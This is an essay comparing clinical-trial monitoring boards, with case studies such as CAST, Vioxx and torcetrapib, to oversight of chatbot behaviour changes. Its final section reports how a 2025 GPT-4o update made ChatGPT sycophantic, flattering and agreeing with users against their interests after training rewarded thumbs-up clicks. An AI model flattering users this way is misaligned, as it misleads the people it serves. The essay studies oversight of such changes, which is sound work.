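# Independent monitoring boards as oversight for behavior changes in deployed AI

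## What a trial monitoring board does

A monitoring board is a small group of outside experts who look at the results of a clinical trial while it is still running. They can see how patients on the new treatment are doing compared with the other patients, which the company paying for the trial can't. The board advises the company to continue the trial, change it or stop it. Clinical trials have used these boards, also called data and safety monitoring boards (DSMBs) or data monitoring committees (DMCs), since the 1960s.

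AI companies also test changes on people. When a company makes a chatbot more flattering to hundreds of millions of users, for example, it matters who outside the company sees the results and whether any of them can stop the change. A board modeled on those that monitor medical trials is one possible way to provide that oversight. Whether it is a good one depends on how medical boards work in practice, and in some respects they are weaker than their reputation suggests.

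### The trial around the board

Suppose a company sponsors a trial of a new diabetes drug, meaning that it runs the trial and pays for it. (Universities and public funders can also be sponsors.) A computer randomly assigns half the volunteers to the drug and half to a placebo, an inert lookalike. These two groups are called the arms of the trial. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in outcomes between the arms is probably due to the drug. Many trials are also blinded, which means patients and their doctors don't know who is getting which treatment, so their hopes can't influence what they report.

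Suppose a diabetic volunteer on the drug has a heart attack. Diabetics have more heart attacks than other people, so nobody can tell from this one case whether the drug caused it. The doctors record an adverse event, which means any harmful occurrence during the trial, whatever its cause. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the main guidance on these boards from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uses this example to show that only a comparison between arms can reveal this sort of harm. A total of 42 heart attacks is close to useless on its own, but if 30 happened on the drug and 12 on the placebo, in arms of equal size, there is reason to worry.

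Unblinded data show which arm of the trial each outcome belongs to, and an interim analysis is a planned look at the results before the trial is complete. Someone has to look at the results early, or the trial could go on harming people for years. But almost anyone involved in the trial might act differently after seeing the results.

### Why the sponsor does not look

If the doctors running a trial know that the drug seems to be working, they may start recruiting different patients or watch existing ones more or less closely. For this reason, FDA advises sponsors to keep these investigators off the board.

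Seeing interim results creates a subtler problem for the sponsor, because it can cast doubt on later changes to the trial. In *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, the biostatistician Susan Ellenberg (2012) gives the example of a trial testing whether a drug improves heart failure. Halfway through, another team reports that a related drug helps people live longer but does little for heart failure. The sponsor might sensibly want to make survival its main outcome. If the people who decide this have seen none of their own trial's results, the switch does no harm. But if the trial's statistician takes part in the decision and already knows that survival looks good in the drug arm, nobody can show that the statistician wouldn't have quietly discouraged the switch had survival looked bad. The final result is then suspect even if everyone behaved perfectly.

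FDA notes that keeping the sponsor fully blinded may also protect it from securities problems, presumably because a company that doesn't know how its drug is doing has no inside information to misuse.

Early results are also unstable. If investigators check the data often enough, a worthless drug has a good chance of seeming to work at one of the checks. In the early days of clinical trials, investigators routinely reviewed interim data and, as Ellenberg recounts, often stopped as soon as a difference became statistically significant, which made false positives more likely. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians responded with stopping boundaries, which are thresholds fixed in advance that interim results must cross to justify stopping. Boards treat a boundary as strong guidance but can depart from it, for instance when a new safety problem complicates an apparent success.

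Most of this secrecy protects the trial's result rather than its patients. Without a board, that would be fairly alarming, because the people running the trial would be deliberately avoiding evidence of harm they might be causing. The board watches for that harm on their behalf.

### One meeting, from start to finish

Before the first patient enrolls, the board and the sponsor agree on a charter that sets out the board's members, data, meetings, stopping rules and powers. Either side may draft it, but the procedures should be in writing before anyone sees interim results, so that nobody can later suspect that someone changed them to suit the data. How often the board meets depends on how fast patients enroll and how risky the treatment looks. Some trials need only one meeting a year while others need far more, and a safety scare can lead to an extra meeting at short notice.

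Before each meeting, the board's report is prepared by a reporting statistician, who works apart from the sponsor's trial team and keeps the unblinded results from it. In some trials a separate committee has already reviewed the reported heart attacks, without knowing which arm each patient was in, to decide which ones meet the trial's definition. The report has an open part, which pools all the patients and covers matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data, and a closed part, which gives the outcomes by arm. A common precaution is to label the arms only "Group A" and "Group B" and send the key separately, in case a copy reaches the wrong person.

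The sponsor attends the first part of the meeting. Lead investigators may come as well, and sometimes FDA staff. Before leaving, they go through the open part of the report and tell the board things it wouldn't otherwise know, perhaps that a related trial has just published its results or that some hospitals are struggling to collect a certain measurement.

Only the board members and the reporting statistician stay for the closed session, where the diabetes trial's board sees the 30 and the 12. The members have to consider whether chance could explain the gap, because they are comparing dozens of kinds of adverse event and a few will differ between the groups by chance. They also need to know how much the drug helps, since some extra risk that would be intolerable in a drug with no benefit may be tolerable in one that saves lives. FDA considers it usually right to require less rigorous proof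 to stop a trial early for harm than for benefit. If the report doesn't settle the matter, the members can ask for more analyses. The chair seeks consensus, and a charter can specify who votes if that fails.

Finally, the board meets the sponsor again and gives its recommendation. Most often this is to continue, and the written version can then be a single sentence, for which FDA supplies the wording: "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed." The sponsor doesn't find out which arm is ahead, though it can infer that nothing dramatic has happened, a small disclosure that is hard to avoid. If the board is worried, it can recommend steps short of ending the trial: halting enrollment while some doubt is cleared up, lowering the dose, excluding patients at special risk, or warning everyone taking part. With any such advice, it should share only as much data as the sponsor needs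 to make a decision. The minutes of the closed session normally stay within the board until the trial ends, when FDA may ask for them.

All of this is advice. The board can recommend stopping a trial, but the decision belongs to the sponsor, which has generally chosen the board's members and pays them. Ignoring that recommendation is awkward, partly because a safety finding behind it may have to be reported to the regulator.

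### Where the boards came from

Early randomized trials had no monitoring board. Ellenberg writes that the investigators, the funder or a steering committee appointed by the funder monitored the data, that there were no accepted numerical criteria for stopping a trial, and that the results were often widely known.

In 1967 the Greenberg Report, written by a group of outside advisers to the US National Heart Institute, introduced the idea of a formal committee with the specific job of reviewing a trial's accumulating data. The advisers thought that interim monitoring was essential for patients' safety, and that people closely involved in designing and running a trial might not be fully objective about its early results. The Coronary Drug Project, a large trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in men who had survived a heart attack, was under way at the time and became one of the first trials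 to work with such a committee.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, then spread the practice in stages. In 1979 it adopted the principle that every clinical trial should have some provision for monitoring, though in many cases it expected the lead researcher to do it. NIH (1998) required a board for any trial that runs at several sites and carries potential risk for participants. NIH's *Further Guidance on a Data and Safety Monitoring* (2000) added that researchers running smaller, earlier-stage trials must submit a monitoring plan before they begin. Boards became common in drug companies' trials only from the 1990s, partly because more companies were running trials that measured deaths as the outcome, and partly because companies were working more often with government funders who insisted on boards.

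### The rules now, and which trials they cover

Trial monitoring boards are well established, but FDA regulations require a sponsor to have one only for emergency research in which patients may be unable to consent. For other trials, FDA only makes recommendations, and its 2006 guidance is still in effect. In July 2026, FDA's website still listed the revised guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), as a draft that was not in effect.

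The current international standard, E6(R3), is milder still. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry write common guidelines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has applied the main part in the EU since July 2025. A second annex, which covers newer kinds of trial data among other things, follows in January 2027. FDA announced its final version of the main part in the Federal Register (2025), again as non-binding guidance. Under EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), a sponsor "may consider" setting up a board. If it does, the members should have relevant expertise, follow written procedures and document their decisions, and their conflicts of interest should be managed.

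Most trials don't need a board, and FDA acknowledges that boards add expense and administrative work. In its 2006 guidance, FDA recommends one for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness. It also suggests considering one if there are earlier signs of toxicity or if the participants are fragile, such as children, the very old, or people with diminished mental capacity. A short trial of a drug that relieves symptoms generally doesn't need one. Neither does a trial that will end before the board has time to meet, unless the danger is serious. In that case, the sponsor can build in pauses so the board can review one group of patients before the next group starts.

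Boards have come into wider use since then. In its 2024 draft, FDA describes boards in smaller and earlier trials, and some that oversee a drug's entire development program instead of a single trial. Program-wide boards are the most relevant to AI, where updates come too quickly to appoint a new board for each one.

### Bodies that are easy to confuse with it

An ethics committee, which American hospitals and universities call an institutional review board, decides whether a trial may begin. It reads the plan and the consent form and weighs the risks against the likely benefits. It keeps some responsibility once the trial is running, but it generally sees only pooled results. A large trial may have dozens of these committees, each responsible for one hospital, while a single monitoring board covers the whole trial.

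Regulators have legal authority that the board lacks, but they usually don't see the interim comparison. A sponsor that wants to change its trial midway has to ask FDA, so FDA staff generally stay blinded so they can judge the request without knowing whom it would help. They do receive reports of serious and unexpected adverse events during the trial.

A trial's closest equivalent to an auditor is the site monitor, whom the sponsor hires to check that hospitals follow the trial plan and keep proper records. A trial with its paperwork in order could pass an audit even if the drug were killing people.

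A monitoring board is very different from a company's board of directors. Directors can order a halt, which a monitoring board can't. But they answer to the company's owners, and in the medical scheme they count as part of the sponsor, so the interim results have to be kept from them.

### The same vocabulary for a chatbot

A behavior change is any change in how a deployed AI product responds to its users. It may come from a new model, further training of the old one, or an edit to the system prompt, the instructions the company places before every conversation. Adding or removing a feature also counts.

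Companies commonly release such a change gradually in one of two ways. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. This is effectively a randomized trial, though the users may not know they are in one. In a staged rollout, the company releases the change to a small share of users and then to larger shares. This allows a fair comparison only if the company picks the early users at random.

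If something looks wrong, a pause stops the change from reaching more users while someone reviews it, though users who already have the new version may keep it in the meantime. A rollback returns those users to the earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users even when doing so was untruthful or against their interests.

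Nothing in an A/B test stops the people who built a change from watching the interim results and then deciding whether to ship it, which is roughly the arrangement that worried the Greenberg advisers in 1967. The medical rules don't cover such tests on an ordinary consumer chatbot. FDA's guidance applies to drugs, biological products and medical devices, NIH's policy to trials that NIH funds or conducts, and the ICH guideline to trials whose results are meant for a regulator. The chatbot's operator could appoint a monitoring board, but these rules don't require it to.

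It is also unclear whether medicine's own criteria would call for a monitoring board. Most AI updates are quick to roll out and have little effect on any one person, and FDA would probably consider a board unnecessary on both counts. But a product with hundreds of millions of users is bound to reach many people who are very old, ill, or not thinking clearly, and FDA suggests considering a board for trials involving such people even when the treatment looks mild.

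## What monitoring boards have caught and missed in medicine

Monitoring boards have stopped trials in which the treatment was killing people, but they have also let a trial continue while heart attacks accumulated in one arm. The famous cases aren't a fair sample, because case studies rarely cover boards that quietly missed something, though a few of these cases are documented almost meeting by meeting.

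### Two heart drugs that more than doubled the death rate

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with these extra beats died at about four times the usual rate, so doctors expected that suppressing the beats would save lives. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were already on the market for serious rhythm disorders, but no trial had shown that either prevented deaths.

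The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of NIH, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. Patients first tried up to three drugs, the third being moricizine, until one suppressed most of their extra beats. Those who responded then received either that drug or a placebo, chosen at random. The investigators planned to enroll 4,400 people.

The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial designed it to test for benefit, and showing harm was not a main aim. According to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the monitoring board asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the investigators had proposed and added a stopping boundary for harm. This was in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled. The board members called the harm boundary advisory because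 they didn't want it to bind them, and they didn't expect to need it.

The board also decided to look at the results with the arms under code names. In September 1988 it saw that 3 of 576 patients on "Drug X" had died suddenly, against 19 of 571 on "Drug Y". The members chose not to ask which was which. The 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number they expected by the end of the trial, which was supposed to measure the effects of long-term use. They made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

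Drug Y was the real treatment, and DeMets and Friedman note that the gap would have crossed the board's own boundary for harm. In hindsight, the decision looks terrible. But the September figures were wrong because hospitals had not yet reported some of the deaths. The true count then was 10 against 22, which was still worrying but inside the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, it would soon have seen its evidence weaken, in front of a profession that already believed in the drugs.

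The code names are harder to defend. The board wanted them to keep its members objective, but without the key, the members couldn't tell whether 3 deaths in one group and 19 in the other meant the drugs were preventing most sudden deaths or causing them. They therefore couldn't apply the lower standard of proof for harm.

The next warning came from the trial's data center rather than the board. The center summarized the results every month, and in late January 1989 its staff told NHLBI that the gap had widened. NHLBI saw unblinded tables on February 13. The board learned the figures, and which arm was which, in a conference call on March 2. NHLBI, the sponsor, therefore knew before the board did, and FDA now recommends the reverse. This did no harm here, perhaps because NHLBI was not selling a drug.

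The board asked the data center to verify the treatment codes and to search the hospitals for unreported deaths. When the board met on April 16 and 17, these checks had confirmed the findings. Sudden deaths numbered 33 among patients on encainide or flecainide and 9 among those on the matching placebos. The CAST Investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) lists total deaths as 56 of 730 patients (7.7%) on the two drugs and 22 of 725 (3.0%) on placebo. The board recommended dropping both drugs from the trial. It told NHLBI the same day, and the investigators heard the next day. Because many people outside the trial were taking these drugs, the news also went immediately to regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden, and quickly to the public.

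Moricizine stayed in the trial because few patients had taken it and early results slightly favored it. The board also asked for a new design. Everyone in the first version had taken active drugs during the opening weeks, so nobody could tell whether the drugs were dangerous from the start. In the new version, some patients took a placebo for the first two weeks. By April 1991, there had been 12 sudden deaths in one arm during those weeks and 3 in the other. This time the board identified the arms, found that the 12 patients had been on moricizine, and voted to continue for three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the board recommended stopping.

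The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the strongest argument for monitoring boards, because the doctors, investigators and board members had all expected the drugs it tested to help. It also shows how much the board depended on other people's data, since its regular meetings were six months apart and someone else tallied the data every month.

### A billion-dollar drug, abandoned in a day

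Torcetrapib was a Pfizer drug that raised HDL, the so-called good cholesterol. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial, which randomly assigned 15,067 patients to take either torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone. After a year, patients taking torcetrapib had 72% more good cholesterol and 25% less bad cholesterol, but their blood pressure had also risen by about 5 mm Hg.

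The board monitoring Pfizer's torcetrapib trial reviewed the results by arm every month. According to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), it told Pfizer only a month before the trial ended that there was no reason to stop. On December 1, 2006, it recommended ending the trial. By then, 82 patients had died in the torcetrapib arm and 51 in the other arm. Patient Care Online's *Mortality in Phase III Trial Pulls Plug on HDL-Booster* adds that the board had a quarterly analysis that day as well as the monthly safety report.

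*End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) describes the next 24 hours. Pfizer's chief scientist got the news at seven on Saturday morning. Senior executives were on a conference call by eight, and less than three hours later they had decided to stop the trial. They notified FDA that afternoon. That evening they announced that they were ending all development of the drug, on which Pfizer had spent nearly $1 billion.

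Two days earlier, Pfizer's chief executive had said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important new heart treatments in decades. He could say this in good faith because nobody at Pfizer had seen the results by treatment arm. If he had been following the deaths month by month, prosecutors might have investigated the same remark.

Pfizer deserves only limited credit for stopping torcetrapib quickly. As Berenson points out, the drug had not reached the market, so the company would not face the kind of lawsuits that Merck was then facing over Vioxx. After the board's warning, continuing would have meant giving patients a drug that independent experts had just said was killing them. An AI company that receives bad news about a chatbot update already has paying customers using it, and the harm will seldom be as stark.

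In the trial's final analysis, torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58%, with a plausible range from 14% to 119%. Barter and colleagues could not explain why. Judged only by its effect on cholesterol, the drug would have seemed beneficial, as the CAST drugs had when judged by their effect on heartbeats. User ratings could mislead a chatbot's operator in the same way if people like answers that are bad for them.

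### Vioxx

The usual example of a monitoring board that failed involves Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. The VIGOR trial, which began in 1999, compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck wanted to show that rofecoxib caused fewer ulcers and stomach bleeds, and the trial found about half as many.

By November 1999 the board could also see that 79 of roughly 4,000 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart trouble, compared with 41 of a similar number on naproxen. The board voted to continue the trial and meet again a month later. In December the ratio was still about two to one. The board let the trial finish, though it wanted Merck to plan a separate analysis of the heart problems.

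DeMets, Pocock and Julian discuss this sort of predicament in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, in which a trial that everyone hoped would show a benefit starts to suggest harm. VIGOR's board had the added difficulty that the trial had no placebo arm, so the gap could mean that rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or that naproxen was preventing them. The second explanation was possible because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But there was little evidence that naproxen protected anyone's heart, and if that explanation was wrong, rofecoxib was giving patients heart attacks.

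According to press accounts, the board's chair and his wife also owned about $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the post. He replied that he had exercised his independent medical judgment throughout. Ellenberg writes that the discovery surely led many people to believe, fairly or unfairly, that he had judged the safety data less rigorously than he otherwise would have. She adds that such an influence can never be proven or disproven. That seems right, and it is a good reason to choose a chair who owns no stock in the company, but it isn't evidence that a different chair would have stopped VIGOR.

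Merck kept selling rofecoxib for more than four years after VIGOR. It stopped because of another Merck trial, APPROVe, which tested whether the drug could prevent colon polyps in about 2,600 people. APPROVe compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain a difference between the groups. In September 2004 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping it because of heart attacks and strokes. Confirmed events of this kind had occurred in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. Merck then withdrew the drug from the market on September 30 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*).

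Of the boards that monitored Merck's trials of Vioxx, one missed the drug's danger and another caught it. In an interview with NPR (2006), the statistician David DeMets defended the system but conceded that there are practical limits to how far anyone can monitor a drug. PBS NewsHour also reported a charge that Merck had conducted some of its Vioxx research without an outside safety board.

Concern then spread to ADAPT, a trial testing whether naproxen and celecoxib, a relative of rofecoxib, could prevent Alzheimer's disease. In December 2004, Pfizer announced that a celecoxib trial in people at risk of colon polyps was ending because of heart problems. In response, ADAPT's investigators suspended treatment in their own trial, although it had not crossed a stopping boundary. Nissen calls this the wrong way to stop a trial because it left data that nobody could reliably interpret. An AI company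 might do much the same if it withdrew an update because a rival's product was in the news.

### Interim results that escaped

The LIGHT trial shows what can happen when a sponsor learns early results and has a reason to publish them. Orexigen, a small drug company, wanted to sell a weight-loss pill that combines naltrexone and bupropion. The FDA was concerned that the pill might harm the heart, but was willing to approve it based on early results from LIGHT, a large safety trial, provided the trial then continued. Some people at the company therefore had to know the early results, on the understanding that they would keep them confidential.

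The LIGHT trial enrolled 8,910 overweight or obese people at raised risk of heart disease. At the early look, when about a quarter of the planned events had occurred, 35 people on Orexigen's pill had had a heart attack, a stroke or a death from heart disease, against 59 on placebo. The trial was designed to rule out harm, but these early figures suggested a 41% reduction in such events. In March 2015 Orexigen made the figures public through a patent and a stock market filing, and its shares jumped.

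The protective effect that had excited investors was gone by the next look, when about half the planned events had occurred. The totals were then 90 on the pill and 102 on placebo, which means 55 new events on the pill and 43 on placebo since the first look.

The academic researchers leading the trial recommended ending it because of the disclosure, and Orexigen agreed. Patients who have read that a pill protects the heart have less reason to stay in a trial where they might be getting a placebo, and their doctors may treat them differently. LIGHT ended without establishing whether the pill was safe for the heart, which was the trial's purpose.

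The monitoring board had no obvious way to prevent this, because it could keep its own discussions secret but had no power over a patent application. The numbers were accurate when Orexigen published them, but it was too early to draw the conclusions that investors drew from them.

### A board that objected in public

In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a US trial of more than 32,000 people. The trial's monitoring board had seen newer data, with estimates between 69% and 74%. Within hours, it wrote to the company and to federal health officials, objecting that AstraZeneca had used outdated, flattering results.

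The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), another part of NIH, made the concern public shortly after midnight. AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from a pre-planned analysis with a mid-February cutoff. Two days later it published an updated figure of 76%, and the journal article later reported 74%.

The disputed estimates were all well within one another's margins of error, and any of them would have been good news in 2021. Some people thought the board's rebuke did more harm than the original press release, because several European countries had just suspended the same vaccine over blood clots and public confidence was low. The board evidently thought that leaving a misleading figure uncorrected would be worse.

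The case is unusual because the board could report to someone other than AstraZeneca. The US government was helping to pay for the trial, and NIH had set up the board to oversee several COVID-19 vaccine trials. If AstraZeneca had appointed the board, as sponsors ordinarily do, the letter would probably have gone to the company and no further.

### Stopping because a treatment seems not to work

A board can also recommend stopping a trial for futility, meaning it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. Stopping spares patients a pointless treatment and saves the sponsor money, but an early conclusion that a treatment has failed can be as unreliable as an early conclusion that it works.

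Biogen tested aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, in two identical trials with about 3,300 patients in total. In March 2019 the monitoring board's futility analysis found that neither trial was likely to succeed, and Biogen stopped both. Biogen reversed its position in October, because more patients had completed treatment between the cutoff for the futility analysis and the end of the trials. With their results included, patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, while the other trial still showed no benefit.

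The board followed its rule, but the rule was flawed because it combined the two trials on the assumption that the drug would work about equally well in both. When the trials began to diverge, the combined forecast fit neither one. A board that had more freedom or was more suspicious might have asked for a few more months.

It isn't clear that the drug worked, though. In November 2020, FDA's outside advisers voted by a wide margin that the evidence was too weak. FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on the grounds that it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. The dispute was hard to settle partly because the early stop kept many patients from finishing their treatment.

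Later evidence has better supported other contested futility stops. AIM-HIGH tested whether adding niacin, a vitamin that raises good cholesterol, would help heart patients who were already taking a statin. MDedge reports that when the board assessed the results in April 2011, they had crossed a preset boundary for lack of efficacy. Critics, including Philip Barter, who led the torcetrapib paper, complained that the shortened trial was too small to support any conclusion. In 2014 a trial more than seven times as large also found that niacin did not prevent heart attacks or strokes.

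### Stopping early because a treatment works

Trials that a board stops early for benefit tend to exaggerate that benefit, because early results are unstable and most likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance makes the treatment look better than it is. Bassler and colleagues measured this exaggeration in a 2010 review in the medical journal JAMA, comparing 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same treatments that were not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If a treatment cut the risk of some outcome by 20% in the full-length trials, the typical cut in trials stopped early would be about 43%. The exaggeration was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events. For 39 of the 63 medical questions in the review, the full-length trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

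Those figures drew strong objections, which Ellenberg summarizes. Trials that stop early for benefit show larger effects than trials that don't, because a large effect is what makes them stop. Comparing the two groups therefore overstates the bias. Statisticians who object to the figures say the real bias is small and methods exist to correct it. They also question the ethics of withholding a proven lifesaving treatment from half the patients to estimate its effect a little more precisely.

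Both sides have a point, and the disagreement matters most for small trials. A board that stops a trial after fifty events may be acting on chance, while one that stops after thousands is unlikely to be badly wrong. A popular chatbot has so many conversations a day that its operator would rarely lack data on common outcomes, but the operator would lack data on rare and serious ones, where a board would be most useful.

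The same bias affects trials that stop for harm, so a treatment may be somewhat less dangerous than it looked when the board halted its trial. Few people object to this, since abandoning a mildly harmful drug too soon usually loses little.

### A pause in September 2026

A recent case involves harms closer to those people worry about with chatbots. Xenon Pharmaceuticals was testing azetukalner, a drug that calms overactive nerve cells, in people with major depression. Its main trial, X-NOVA2, compared the drug with placebo over six weeks. On September 17, 2026, the company reported neuropsychiatric adverse events in its depression and bipolar trials and stopped enrolling patients in them. It did not say what the events were.

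Psychiatric Times' *Ahead of Topline Data* (2026) describes the pause as voluntary and says that Xenon made it in consultation with its monitoring board. The decision was therefore the company's, though the board may have pressed for it or simply agreed. Patients already in the trials kept taking their assigned treatment, and the company's epilepsy trials continued as before.

Xenon called the pause a precaution and expected it to be temporary. It said the events were consistent with what was already known about the drug, although an earlier trial in 168 people with depression had not shown them. It also wanted to examine whether a different dosing plan would make the drug easier to tolerate. *Xenon shares fall following depression trial pause* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the company's shares fell by as much as 30% the next morning.

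X-NOVA2 never resumed enrollment. It had recruited about 360 of its planned 450 patients, and in November Xenon said it would analyze the data from those patients and publish the results in December. The results will be the first public comparison of these events between drug and placebo in a large trial, and what happens to the other psychiatric trials depends on them.

This is a milder outcome than in CAST or ILLUMINATE and probably a more typical use of a board. The company halted further exposure while the harm was still uncertain, without waiting for the data to cross a formal boundary. The missing fifth of the patients will make the results somewhat less precise. The share price also shows why a sponsor might hesitate to take even a temporary precaution.

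### How often sponsors listen

In most of these cases the sponsor did what the board advised. This is weak evidence of how sponsors behave in general, because a recommendation that a company ignores may never become public. A proper count would require access to the recommendations, which boards and sponsors normally keep confidential.

Published trial reports often leave out basic details about monitoring boards. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* (Fernandes, van der Lee and Offringa, 2009) covered trials involving children published in eight leading journals between 2005 and 2007. Of the 648 trials, 110 mentioned a monitoring board, an interim analysis or an early stop. Of the 89 that mentioned a board, only 33 said whether it was independent of industry sponsors. None gave all the details the reviewers looked for, such as who the members were and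 what they monitored.

Thirty-two of the trials had stopped early. Of those, 22 reported no stopping guidelines fixed in advance, 11 did not mention a board, and five did not make clear why they had stopped. Some of these trials may have had good rules and boards that the articles left out. But even though the articles appeared in leading medical journals, outsiders could not tell from them whether a trial had stopped for good reason or for convenience.

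Even an accurate count of how often sponsors follow their boards' advice could mislead, because sponsors can influence a recommendation before the board makes it, and a sponsor that does this will follow nearly all the advice it gets. Ellenberg writes that staff from the sponsor, NHLBI, sat in on the monitoring of the Women's Health Initiative, a very large set of trials in older women. They saw the interim results, would not let the board meet without them, and sometimes pressed it on what to recommend. NHLBI wrote in a 2009 account of its procedures that when it was unhappy with a recommendation, it worked with the board on a revised version that NHLBI would accept.

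NHLBI has since allowed its boards to meet without its staff, and NIAID keeps staff who are scientifically involved in a study away from the interim monitoring. A little surprisingly, the public funder needed this reform more than the drug companies, which had already accepted that they should leave the room. NHLBI had no product to protect, but it had prestige invested in its trials, and many board members relied on NIH for their research funding.

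### Why some boards succeeded

ILLUMINATE and VIGOR make the most useful comparison. Both sponsors were large drug companies with a lot of money at stake. The VIGOR board let its trial continue after seeing 79 serious events against 41, a wider relative gap than the 82 deaths against 51 that led the ILLUMINATE board to stop its trial.

Part of the reason is that ILLUMINATE's board counted only deaths in that tally, and deaths are more serious than a mix of deaths and heart trouble. Rofecoxib also prevented stomach bleeds, so the VIGOR board had a benefit to weigh against the harm. But I think the other arm of the trial matters most.

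In ILLUMINATE everyone took atorvastatin, so torcetrapib was the only likely explanation for the extra deaths. In VIGOR the two groups took different drugs, so the board could attribute the difference in outcomes to either one. An A/B test of a chatbot isolates the effect of an update well, as ILLUMINATE did for torcetrapib, but like VIGOR it has no neutral comparison group, so it won't reveal harm that the old version was already causing.

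How often the boards saw data also mattered. ILLUMINATE's board received fresh results every month. CAST's board was scheduled to meet every six months, and it learned of the worsening trend early only because the data center was checking the results between meetings. DeMets and Friedman conclude that a board should be in place before a trial starts and receive current data from the beginning. They also credit the boundary for harm, which the CAST board had adopted when almost nobody thought it would matter.

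In LIGHT and the AstraZeneca dispute, things went wrong at a different point, after the results had reached people who stood to gain from publishing them. AstraZeneca's board could at least take its objections to a government agency that was prepared to speak up, but in LIGHT, Orexigen's disclosure was public before anyone could respond.

The evidence that members' financial interests influence board decisions is weaker than its prominence suggests. VIGOR is the only one of these cases in which a member's finances became an issue, and the trial's lack of a placebo arm explains the board's decision about as well as the chair's stock holdings do.

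In the two clearest successes, the evidence was deaths, which are hard to miss and need little interpretation. Xenon and its board had to judge neuropsychiatric events, which are harder to define and to grade by severity. Most of the harm a chatbot might do would be closer to these events than to deaths.

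## How chatbot behavior changes are released and withdrawn today

AI companies usually test a behavior change before releasing it to everyone, but their own staff run the tests, read the results and decide what to release. In most of the cases below, someone at the company had a warning before the public noticed a problem. The company didn't stop the change, either because the people with the warning had no power to do so or because the decision-makers put more trust in figures that looked better.

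### From training to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how the company releases and withdraws behavior changes. OpenAI published it in May 2025, after a bad update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI has since promised changes to this procedure, and other companies may work differently.

To update a chatbot, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, which measure things the company wants, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Staff decide how much each signal counts. They try many small adjustments separately, then combine the promising ones into a single candidate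 update.

Staff then run offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions and no live users, to score the candidate on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. A separate set of safety tests can block a launch. In spring 2025 these mostly checked whether a malicious user could get dangerous help, but they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but it used them more to track progress than to block launches. For its most capable models, it also tested whether they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and brought in outside testers to look for new risks.

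In-house experts then talk to the candidate model at length to notice things that the scores don't measure. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check." These testers see whole conversations, but they produce opinions, which decision-makers can easily override with quantitative results.

After that, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users. It compares how often people click thumbs up or thumbs down, which answer they prefer when shown two side by side, and how much they use the product. This is the only step that resembles a clinical trial, but OpenAI could not tell from the measures it lists whether those users were better off a month later.

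If the company decides to launch, it sends the update to all users and watches their feedback. It can respond to problems quickly by editing the system prompt, or more slowly by returning all users to the old model.

A rollout can take as little as a day or two. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to everyone over two days. In June 2026 it changed the tone of a later model. *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that paying users got the change first and free users would follow within a day. A staged rollout protects people only if someone examines the results between stages, and a day is too short to learn much beyond whether the servers can handle the load and whether users are complaining.

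### The update that flattered everyone

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI tested updates to GPT-4o. In April 2025, the company's engineers built many versions of the model, hoping to improve its science, coding and intuition. The company narrowed these to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

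Part of the reason was that OpenAI had added a reward signal to training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down often identifies a bad answer, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. The update also changed the model's use of memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

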